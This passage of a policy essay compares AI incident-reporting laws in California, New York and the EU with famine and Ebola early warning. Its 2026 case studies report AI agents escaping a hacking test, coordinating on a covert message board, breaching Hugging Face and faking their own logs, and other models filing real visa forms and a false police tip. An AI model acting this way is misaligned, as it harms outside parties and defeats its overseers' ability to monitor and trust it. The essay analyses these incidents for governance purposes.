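- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
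- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

All of these except the deception clause require harm to have already happened, so California's rule is closer to the famine scale's death-rate criterion than to Annex 2.

New York's RAISE Act uses very similar definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it keeps the exception for evaluations. It gives companies much less time, however, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of harms:

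| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Nearly the same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
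| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU duty applies only to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

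California's emergency office also accepts reports from the public through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review.

New York is still setting up its system. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

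### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using software tools. It switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Once out, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

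OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the first signs to May. On 8 May, during training, an agent that needed the internet to complete a task tried and failed to reach it through a server that supplied software to the agents. Within a week, agents were using the same server to leave each other notes, which grew into a shared message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

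On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the message board was.

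The breach began the following day. Agents built a new message board, found another way onto the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* counts roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

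Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it didn't know which model was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. By 20 July the two companies had worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

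By the 7-1-7 standard, OpenAI did well on notification and badly on detection. It told Hugging Face one day after the alert of 19 July, but the alert came 11 days after the agents began the activity that led to the breach, and 72 days after the first escape attempt in May. Staff had seen warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and had handled each as a separate problem. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

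A reporting deadline would have made little difference. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after it announced the incident. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen two days after the announcement. A duty to report near misses might have helped more, because the compromise that OpenAI discovered on 5 July would probably have qualified. Somebody outside the company could then have asked whether it was safe to resume testing two days later.

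OpenAI says the setting was unusual. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means the danger was greatest in a setting that customers and the public never see.

### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion, so the deception clause was the only remaining ground for requiring a report.

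The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it, ExploitGym, to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would tamper with the company's records or attack an outside business. Even on this narrower reading of the exception, a regulator would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

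A test modelled on Annex 2 would probably have produced a different result. Its questions might be whether an AI incident is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other organisations, and whether others are likely to cut off access in response. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", and it had spread to another company and to accounts on four other services. Answering yes to the second and third questions would have been enough to require a report.

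Such a test is weak because "unusual" is hard to define for AI agents. Epidemiologists know roughly how much cholera to expect in a given place and month, but nobody has a comparable baseline for AI agents, so for the next few years almost any strange behaviour could count as unusual. A regulator would need to publish examples and revise them often.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's voluntary code covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and allows five days for a first report. But GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

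The independent investigation that did take place depended on OpenAI's consent. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Mission Local reports that they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. They also covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May.

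### Anthropic's late discoveries

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken unintended actions on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

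Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. As with the Hugging Face breach, most of the delay came before detection, so a strict reporting deadline would have shortened it by only a few days.

Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), calls the impact minimal, but the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a sensible response to a near miss, because the harm depended largely on luck. A model that leaves its practice environment to submit a visa form could have submitted a payment or a prescription if its task had been different.

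### Seven proposals and the case against them

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September, makes seven recommendations. Each one addresses a weakness that the cases of 2026 exposed:

| Recommendation | A 2026 example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | The visa applications did no known harm, so California's definition doesn't appear to cover them |
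| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR's investigators had agreed to leave out OpenAI's response |
| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it | Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents faked parts of their own logs |
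| Test "safe harbours", or legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Companies may fear that a report will become evidence against them |
| Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share lessons across the industry | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents found another way out within days |

The examples are a reading of the year's events and not GovAI's own list, though its brief relies heavily on the Hugging Face case.

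State officials have resisted a much wider duty. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security breach. A wider duty would risk overloading the office that receives the reports. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 oversteps its instructions in some minor way, a rule that covered every case would produce 3,650 reports a year from that company alone, and a small office could easily miss an important one.

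Disease surveillance uses different channels for urgent and routine cases. A doctor telephones the health department about a single suspected case of Ebola, but flu cases go into a weekly total. AI companies could similarly report a serious escape within 72 hours and submit a quarterly count of minor oversteps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

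Legal risk is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. But too broad a shield would let a company avoid liability for negligence by reporting it. American aviation has a workable compromise. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

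Other critics think the new laws are aimed too narrowly. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on training compute can't account for agents, whose danger depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They also note that a developer that releases a model for anyone to run can't see what goes wrong afterwards. They would extend the duty to report to the whole supply chain, including businesses that build products on other companies' models. That would catch more incidents, but many of those businesses have no security team to investigate them.

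### Reporting to Washington, and to Beijing

The US government began setting up its own process in October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how companies would report them. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation.

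According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts whether or not it affects anybody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes events in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent wasn't the primary cause.

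These definitions would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the visa applications, and they apply even if no one was hurt. In that respect they are much closer to Annex 2 than California's law is. But the guidance is voluntary, while California's narrower rule carries penalties.

Several leading AI developers have also agreed among themselves to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In late 2025 it was unclear how they were using the agreement.

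No international treaty on AI incidents exists. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed to China an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to OffSeq's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The proposal came up in wider trade and diplomatic talks, and there is no public detail on what would count as an incident.

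A two-country system would cover the developers of most frontier models. However, it would have no equivalent of WHO, which can ask a government to verify a report from a journalist or doctor. Each country would depend on the other's willingness to admit a failure, and governments have often hidden outbreaks for fear of the economic cost. Each could start by reporting incidents that the other is likely to discover anyway, such as an escaped agent attacking computers in the other's territory.

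### Why counts are not rates

Even if every company followed the rules, a rising number of reports wouldn't prove that AI was becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* explains that a raw count mixes together three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Exposure is how much people use a system, the harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and the share reported is the fraction of those events that reach whoever is counting. The table follows an imaginary AI agent from one year to four possible versions of the next:

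| | Tasks | Harms per million tasks | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use grows, agent gets safer | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| The same, with a new reporting law | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Agent gets more dangerous, companies say less | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Nothing changes except reporting | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

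Reports double in the second row although each task has become half as risky, and they fall in the fourth row although each task has become twice as risky. Someone who saw only the last column would get the direction of the change in risk wrong in both cases.

Total harm matters as well as the harm rate. In the second row, the agent is safer per task but harms twice as many people in total. An engineer checking whether a safeguard works needs the rate, while a hospital or insurer planning for next year needs the total. The framework therefore estimates trends in harm and exposure separately before it puts a type of incident into a category such as Escalating, Mitigating or Receding. If the data are too weak to support one of these, it uses the category Unclassifiable.

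The share of incidents that get reported seems to have changed sharply in 2026. Matias and Zhang describe how, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some had happened months earlier. A graph of incidents by date of disclosure would show a surge in the summer and autumn, but at least part of that surge would come from companies searching their records for the first time.

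A report of "no known incidents" is almost meaningless unless the company also says how many runs it checked and how carefully. If no agent escapes in 1,000 test runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. After a million runs without an escape, the upper limit would be about 3 in a million.

### A test against self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to see how misleading a public incident database can be. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and file the number of miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories. They wanted to know whether the database alone could show which stage a type of incident had reached. They defined six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic:

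- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody was looking.
- **Rare occurrence:** incidents are sporadic and infrequent for the amount of use.
- **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- **Endemic and unmitigated:** incidents have settled at a persistently high rate.
- **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
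- **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and minor because controls work.

The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports came an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports can raise an average, so the typical delay may be much shorter. Still, delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. If 40 percent of incidents usually appear in the database within three months, and 8 have appeared for the latest quarter, the eventual total for that quarter will probably be about 20.

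The researchers used the same rules to assign phases to both sets of records over the 85 months in which they overlapped. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting produced no significant match either.

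The two sources measure slightly different things, so some disagreement was inevitable. A car that scrapes a bumper at low speed has to appear in the state's records but will rarely make the news. Even so, a regulator who relied on the database would have seen no incidents in 54 percent of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state in every month.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles. Abraham and colleagues estimate that incidents per million miles fell, and attribute the steady count to growth in driving. But the evidence for a decline is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 percent of the time if the true rate had not changed.

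### What experts can add

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports themselves, concentrating on California and leaving out Teslas because a human driver was supervising. They looked for events that marked a change in the number of self-driving cars on the road and found three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the start of faster expansion when its rival Cruise entered the state in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the state's collision records.

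This is a reasonable approach, but the demonstration is a weak test of it because the researchers already knew the industry's history and had the official records to compare with their reading. A stronger test would give the database to several panels that had not seen those records and check whether they reached the same answer. They might not, since IPC committees have weighed similar evidence about hunger differently.

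The researchers' other example, deepfakes, has no official records to check against. They studied 296 incidents of faked images, audio or video. They estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After adjusting for exposure and media attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, although raw counts didn't surge until 2023. If that is right, the adjusted figures would have given about a year's more warning. But bookmarks are a poor guide to how many people use a tool, and they don't show what people use it for.

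AI developers could provide far better exposure data than this, since they know how many tasks their agents carry out. California law doesn't require the state's reporting form to include that number. The form must cover only the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The state's annual summaries could therefore list incidents without showing whether they came from a thousand agent runs or a billion. If companies also reported the number of runs and the share they had checked for misbehaviour, regulators could calculate a rate without publishing any trade secrets.

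## Why clear warnings went unanswered: Somalia 2011 and Ebola 2014

Regulators would know more about AI than they do today if they had accurate incident rates, but good information doesn't guarantee a response. Analysts forecast Somalia's 2011 famine months ahead, but donors gave more in the month after the UN declared it than in the seven months before. Doctors warned in March 2014 that an Ebola outbreak in West Africa was unusually dangerous, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until August.

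### Somalia, from the first warning to the declaration

In January 2010 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, withdrew from southern and central Somalia. Armed groups had repeatedly attacked its staff, and UN monitors were about to report that fighters were taking some of its food. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that governed most of the area, then banned WFP from returning. WFP remained formally responsible for food aid there, but Bailey found that the committee it led didn't meet in the last five months of 2010, when the first drought warnings were coming in.

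FEWS NET and FSNAU issued those warnings because they expected La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific cycle, which tends to bring drought to East Africa. In *2011 famine in South Somalia*, Nur, Busili and colleagues list the main alerts issued while they were FSNAU's nutrition analysts. ENN's *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought* summarises Oxfam and Save the Children's review of how agencies and donors responded.

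| Date | What analysts reported | What agencies and donors did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | La Niña could badly reduce the next harvest | WFP had already left the south |
| November 2010 | Early help for farmers and herders could soften the drought | UN agencies appealed for $530 million, using surveys from before the rains failed |
| January 2011 | Crops had failed and water was running short | Agencies left the appeal unchanged |
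| 15 March 2011 | Famine was possible in parts of the south if the next rains failed | Most agencies did not expand their work enough |
| May–June 2011 | The rains were poor and food prices reached a record | Foreign media began to cover the crisis |
| 20 July 2011 | Two areas were in famine | Donors had given $309 million so far that year |
| August 2011 | Three more areas were in famine | Donors had given $625 million by 20 August, and the appeal rose above $1 billion |

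The table leaves out most of the warnings. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from the two services together. In the March alert, FEWS NET named famine as the worst case and warned that even average rains would leave food critically short until May or June. It advised agencies to start planning a large response immediately.

FEWS NET's own assessment, *When early warning is not enough*, describes these warnings as unusually early, frequent and good. FEWS NET may be inclined to rate its own forecasts favourably, but *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) also judged them "sufficient, timely, and robust".

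Donors gave about $1.5 million a day in the first 200 days of 2011 and about $10 million a day in the month after the famine declaration. Relief work expanded, the late-2011 rains were good, and the UN declared the famine over on 3 February 2012.

### How many people died before the declaration

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, in addition to the roughly 290,000 who would have died anyway. About half of the 258,000 were children under five. The estimate uses household surveys where they existed and, elsewhere, a statistical model that predicted death rates from wages, grain prices, fighting, epidemics and the presence of aid. The total depends on the normal death rates assumed, and it ranged from 143,000 to 273,000 across three methods.

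About 30,000 more people than normal died each month at the peak, from May to August 2011, according to FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* (2013). At that rate, about 79,000 of the 258,000 deaths, or 31 percent, occurred between 1 May and the famine declaration on 20 July. About 81,000 more occurred between the declaration and the end of October, if September and October had just over 20,000 deaths each.

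That leaves about 98,000 deaths in the seven months before May 2011 and the six months after October. If half of them came before May, about 128,000 people, or half of the total, died before the declaration. That share would be 31 percent if none of them came before May and 69 percent if all of them did.

Surveys covered little of the period before May 2011, so the estimates of early deaths come mostly from the model. But Checchi and Robinson are confident that deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before agencies expanded their work. Even at the lowest share, nearly 80,000 people died after the first warnings and before the declaration that brought in the money. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) reports that the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia conceded that the 2010 warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action".

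### Why an official might prefer to wait

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and warning services to find out why donors waited. He found that donor bureaucracies blame officials much more readily for wasted money than for delay. If an official funds early action and the crisis never comes, anyone can trace the decision to that official, but when several donors wait and people die, nobody can say whose money would have made the difference.

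| | The crisis comes | The crisis doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| The official pays early | Fewer people die, but it is hard to prove how many | The official gets the blame for wasting public money |
| The official waits | People die, and many donors share the blame | Nobody notices |

One aid worker told Bailey that asking donors for early money meant asking officials "to put their jobs on the line".

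Suppose an official expects 10 points of blame for paying early if no crisis comes, but only 2 for waiting if one does, because five donors would share the blame for delay. If the chance of a crisis is p, paying early brings an average of 10 × (1 − p) points of blame and waiting brings 2 × p. The two are equal when p is 10/12, so an official who wants to minimize blame will wait until a crisis is 83 percent likely.

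The official's government should act much sooner. Bailey cites estimates for Wajir, a dry district in Kenya, where early action against a drought would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 33 percent. In southern Ethiopia, where the costs were $209 million and $1,614 million, the threshold is 13 percent. These estimates are rough and specific to two places, but they suggest that acting early can save money even when most alarms are false.

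Aid agencies had similar problems. In one, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would push them over budget. The agency had funds for this purpose, but the staff didn't know about them. Others forwarded a warning by email and thought they had done their duty. Bailey also found that agencies often kept no record of who had decided not to respond, or whether anyone had decided at all.

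Interviews are imperfect evidence of motives, because people may prefer to blame the system they work in. But the same delay occurred in places with very different politics. Donors were also slow to respond to the 2011 drought in Kenya and Ethiopia, as they had been in Niger in 2005.

### Counter-terrorism law and al-Shabaab

Bailey considers politics more important than bureaucracy, and the politics in Somalia were unusually bad. The United States had designated al-Shabaab a terrorist organisation, so aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison under American law if their supplies ended up with the group. Aid to southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the US cut its contribution.

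Daniel Maxwell and Nisar Majid blame both sides in their book *Famine in Somalia*. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, Maxwell said that before the famine declaration, governments clearly put counter-terrorism ahead of saving lives. Some agencies were so afraid of prosecution or bad publicity that they left areas they could still reach. Al-Shabaab had also expelled agencies or threatened them until they left. According to Feinstein International Center's *Dan Maxwell presents on the 2011 Somalia famine*, the group opposed food aid in particular, which it blamed for the weakness of Somali farming.

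Al-Shabaab banned WFP before the famine, but Seal and Bailey date its ban on 16 other agencies to November 2011, when the famine was already under way. If that date is right, the later ban can't explain why help was slow to start. However, a report Bailey published earlier in the same year as their paper places that ban in the run-up to the famine.

Maxwell doubts some analysts' view that al-Shabaab's restrictions would have made a famine unavoidable even if money had come early. What happened after the famine was declared gives him some support. Agencies sent cash through the informal money-transfer companies that Somalis abroad already used to support their relatives. Traders, who were better than aid workers at getting through the front lines, brought in the food. Families spent the money overwhelmingly on food and on repaying debts, most of which came from buying food.

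Agencies could probably have done some of this months earlier. One obstacle was WFP, which kept arguing for food deliveries over cash even after it had left the area. Its country offices earned a margin on the value of the food they delivered, so they had a financial reason to prefer food.

Counter-terrorism law and the bans are therefore a good explanation of why Somalia suffered more than its neighbours. They don't explain why donors were also late in Kenya and Ethiopia. The incentives of individual officials explain that better. Ethiopia also had a safety-net programme that gave cash or food to about 7.6 million people, which made the slow response there less deadly.

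### When every year is an emergency

Donors had seen alarming figures from Somalia for years. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Many surveys before 2011 had found more than 1 death per 10,000 people a day, a level that usually indicates an emergency. Officials who had read several such reports could reasonably ask what was different this time.

By early 2011, analysts knew that the harvest in southern Somalia was only 19 percent of average, far worse than in an ordinary bad year. A comparison like this is more useful than another warning that a threshold has been crossed, because it shows how far conditions have moved from what people are used to.

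Donors also wanted a different kind of forecast. One told Bailey that a February warning of a possible severe crisis was "not useful to unlock resources". Officials responded to deaths and malnutrition, but most early warnings described rainfall, prices and the number of people at risk. FEWS NET could have estimated how many people would die without more aid, though the estimate would have been very uncertain.

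The UN appeal made the problem worse because agencies kept asking for about the same amount of money while FEWS NET's warnings grew more urgent. They thought donors would reject a larger request, and one person told Bailey that a new appeal "would have looked ridiculous" when donors had funded only 35 percent of the old one. Donors could then point to the unchanged appeal as a sign that needs hadn't grown.

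### Disagreement as an excuse

Some officials said the warnings had been unclear. WFP's regional director, Valerie Guarnieri, told VOA that nobody had sounded the alarm loudly or clearly enough. Several organisations monitored hunger in the Horn of Africa, and some were less worried than FEWS NET. Bailey thinks this may have made at least one major donor less certain.

But he concludes that decision-makers mostly used the differences as an "escape hatch", a reason to say they couldn't act yet. Several evaluations found the overall message clear enough to justify acting much earlier. FEWS NET and FSNAU, the two most important sources on Somalia, had also worked together to make sure they agreed.

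Events in the Sahel a year later also support his view. Analysts disagreed more about the Sahel in 2012 than they had about Somalia in 2011, yet donors acted sooner, which is the reverse of what we would expect if disagreement had been the main obstacle. Disagreement did cause some delay, since aid workers complained in 2012 that arguments over severity were slowing the response. But officials can evidently act despite a disagreement if they want to, and they can nearly always find one to justify waiting.

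### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic began in December 2013 in a forest village in Guinea. Laboratory tests identified the virus in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. Eight days later Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating the patients, called the epidemic unprecedented because cases were scattered over such a wide area. A WHO spokesman replied that the outbreak was still relatively small.

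New cases fell in late April, and many officials thought the worst was over. By June the virus was spreading in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, and MSF said the epidemic was out of control. Countries had reported about 930 deaths when WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, and about 11,300 by the end of the epidemic.

About 92 percent of the recorded deaths therefore came after the declaration, a far higher share than in Somalia. Ebola spreads from person to person, so delay increases the number of people who need help as well as the time they spend without it. If cases double every four weeks, there will be four times as many after an eight-week delay.

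WHO appointed an independent panel, led by Barbara Stocking, to review its response. The panel reported in July 2015 that WHO had delayed the declaration without justification, that it lacked the capacity and culture for emergency work, and that its leaders had been reluctant to challenge governments. It also recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could raise concern without declaring a full emergency. Governments never added one to the treaty, and the new level they agreed on in 2024 is above the existing alarm.

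Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that senior WHO staff discussed a declaration in early June. Some worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Those fears had some basis, because the panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states later imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO hadn't recommended.

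In 2009, WHO declared a flu pandemic that turned out to be milder than many people had feared, and European politicians accused it of exaggerating. That criticism may have made its leaders more cautious about raising an alarm in 2014, though this is hard to prove. As in Somalia, whoever raised a false alarm would have been easy to blame, while the harm from delay fell mainly on people with no say in the decision.

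### What donors learned from Somalia

Donors and agencies were embarrassed by Somalia and determined to do better in the Sahel. After a poor harvest, Niger's president asked for help in October 2011. European officials gave money early, and one charity worker told Bailey that donors had offered Niger "almost a blank cheque". WFP had a supply line in place six months before the crisis peaked.

This time, some of the warnings were too strong. FEWS NET expected the worst-hit areas to reach Crisis (Phase 3), which is serious but fairly common in the months before a Sahelian harvest, but the European Commission and at least two large charities raised the possibility of famine. Parts of the Horn of Africa were in Emergency (Phase 4) at the time and got less attention. About 18 million people in the Sahel did need help, and a large funding gap opened later in the year, so the early money wasn't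 wasted. But donors seem to have responded as much to the memory of Somalia as to the forecasts. Exaggerated warnings also make later ones easier to dismiss.

Somalia faced another severe drought in 2017. The warning services raised the alarm early in the year, and the UN launched an appeal to prevent a famine. Donors responded within months, and no famine followed. Seal, Checchi and colleagues (2017) warned in *A weak health response is increasing the risk of excess mortality* that health care was lagging behind food aid, although infectious disease was likely to be a major cause of death.

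*Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* estimates about 44,700 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, with a plausible range of 19,400 to 163,800. That is probably far fewer than in 2010–12. Earlier aid is probably part of the reason, but the two droughts differed. By 2017 Somalia had an internationally recognised government, and al-Shabaab had lost several of the towns it held in 2011, which made it easier to deliver aid.

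The improvement didn't last. The rains failed repeatedly from late 2020, and analysts again issued warnings, but in April 2022 UN agencies said that donors had supplied less than 5 percent of the money needed for the year. The war in Ukraine was taking up much of the donors' attention and raising grain prices. Most of the increase in aid came in the second half of 2022, after analysts had projected famine for two districts, and it arrived in time to keep both below the famine threshold.

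*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates that the two later crises caused similar numbers of excess deaths, and that neither approached the toll of 2010–12. The later drought lasted much longer, so we would have expected it to cause more deaths if the responses had been equally good. Because the comparison can't separate the effect of the drought from the effect of the aid, we can't use it to judge how much the earlier response in 2017 helped. The comparison does show that donors who have acted early once may not do so again, since the incentives Bailey described hadn't changed.

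### Who pays for an AI false alarm, and who pays for delay

The same question applies to AI officials and executives, although this comparison is an inference that nobody has tested in an AI company. Suppose the head of a company's safety team recommends holding back a new model for a month. The company loses a month of sales, a competitor may release first, and everyone knows who made the recommendation. Nobody will ever know if the delay prevents an attack, but it will look like a mistake if the extra testing finds nothing.

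If the company releases the model on schedule and criminals use it, the damage falls on hospitals, banks and their customers. Investigators may not be able to tell that the attackers used AI, and several companies may have had models that could have helped with the attack. The company's position is similar to that of an aid official who waits while four other donors also wait.

The burdens were divided in a similar way in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI would have lost some time by stopping it, while the harm from missing the danger fell largely on another company. There is no evidence that the staff made this comparison, and they may simply have misread the alert. But somebody unsure about an alert will find it easier to let a test continue if stopping it would immediately set back their own team.

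AI developers build the models that do the damage, whereas aid donors didn't cause the drought in Somalia. Courts, customers and regulators can therefore hold a developer responsible, which makes delay more expensive for the company. The breach did bring OpenAI an investigation and a lot of bad publicity. This pressure is strongest when people can trace the harm to a particular model, as they could in that case, and weaker for ordinary misuse, which is harder to trace.

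Suppose that holding back an AI model for a month costs its developer $50 million. Releasing it now carries a 5 percent chance of an attack that does $2 billion of damage, and the extra month would remove that risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the delay is worth its cost to society. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, releasing now costs it $10 million on average, while waiting costs it $50 million. A more accurate test might change the 5 percent estimate, but the developer would still expect to pay only a tenth of the damage.

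Government officials have a similar problem. A regulator who asks a company to wait may face complaints from the company, its investors and politicians who fear falling behind China. The people the delay might protect don't know who they are, so they are unlikely to thank the regulator.

Bailey found that agencies kept no record of decisions to do nothing, which suggests an easy remedy. After an alert, a company could require a named executive to sign the decision to continue and give reasons, just as somebody has to approve a decision to stop. In the earlier example of the aid official, raising the blame for delay from 2 points to 10 would lower the official's threshold for acting from 83 percent to 50 percent.

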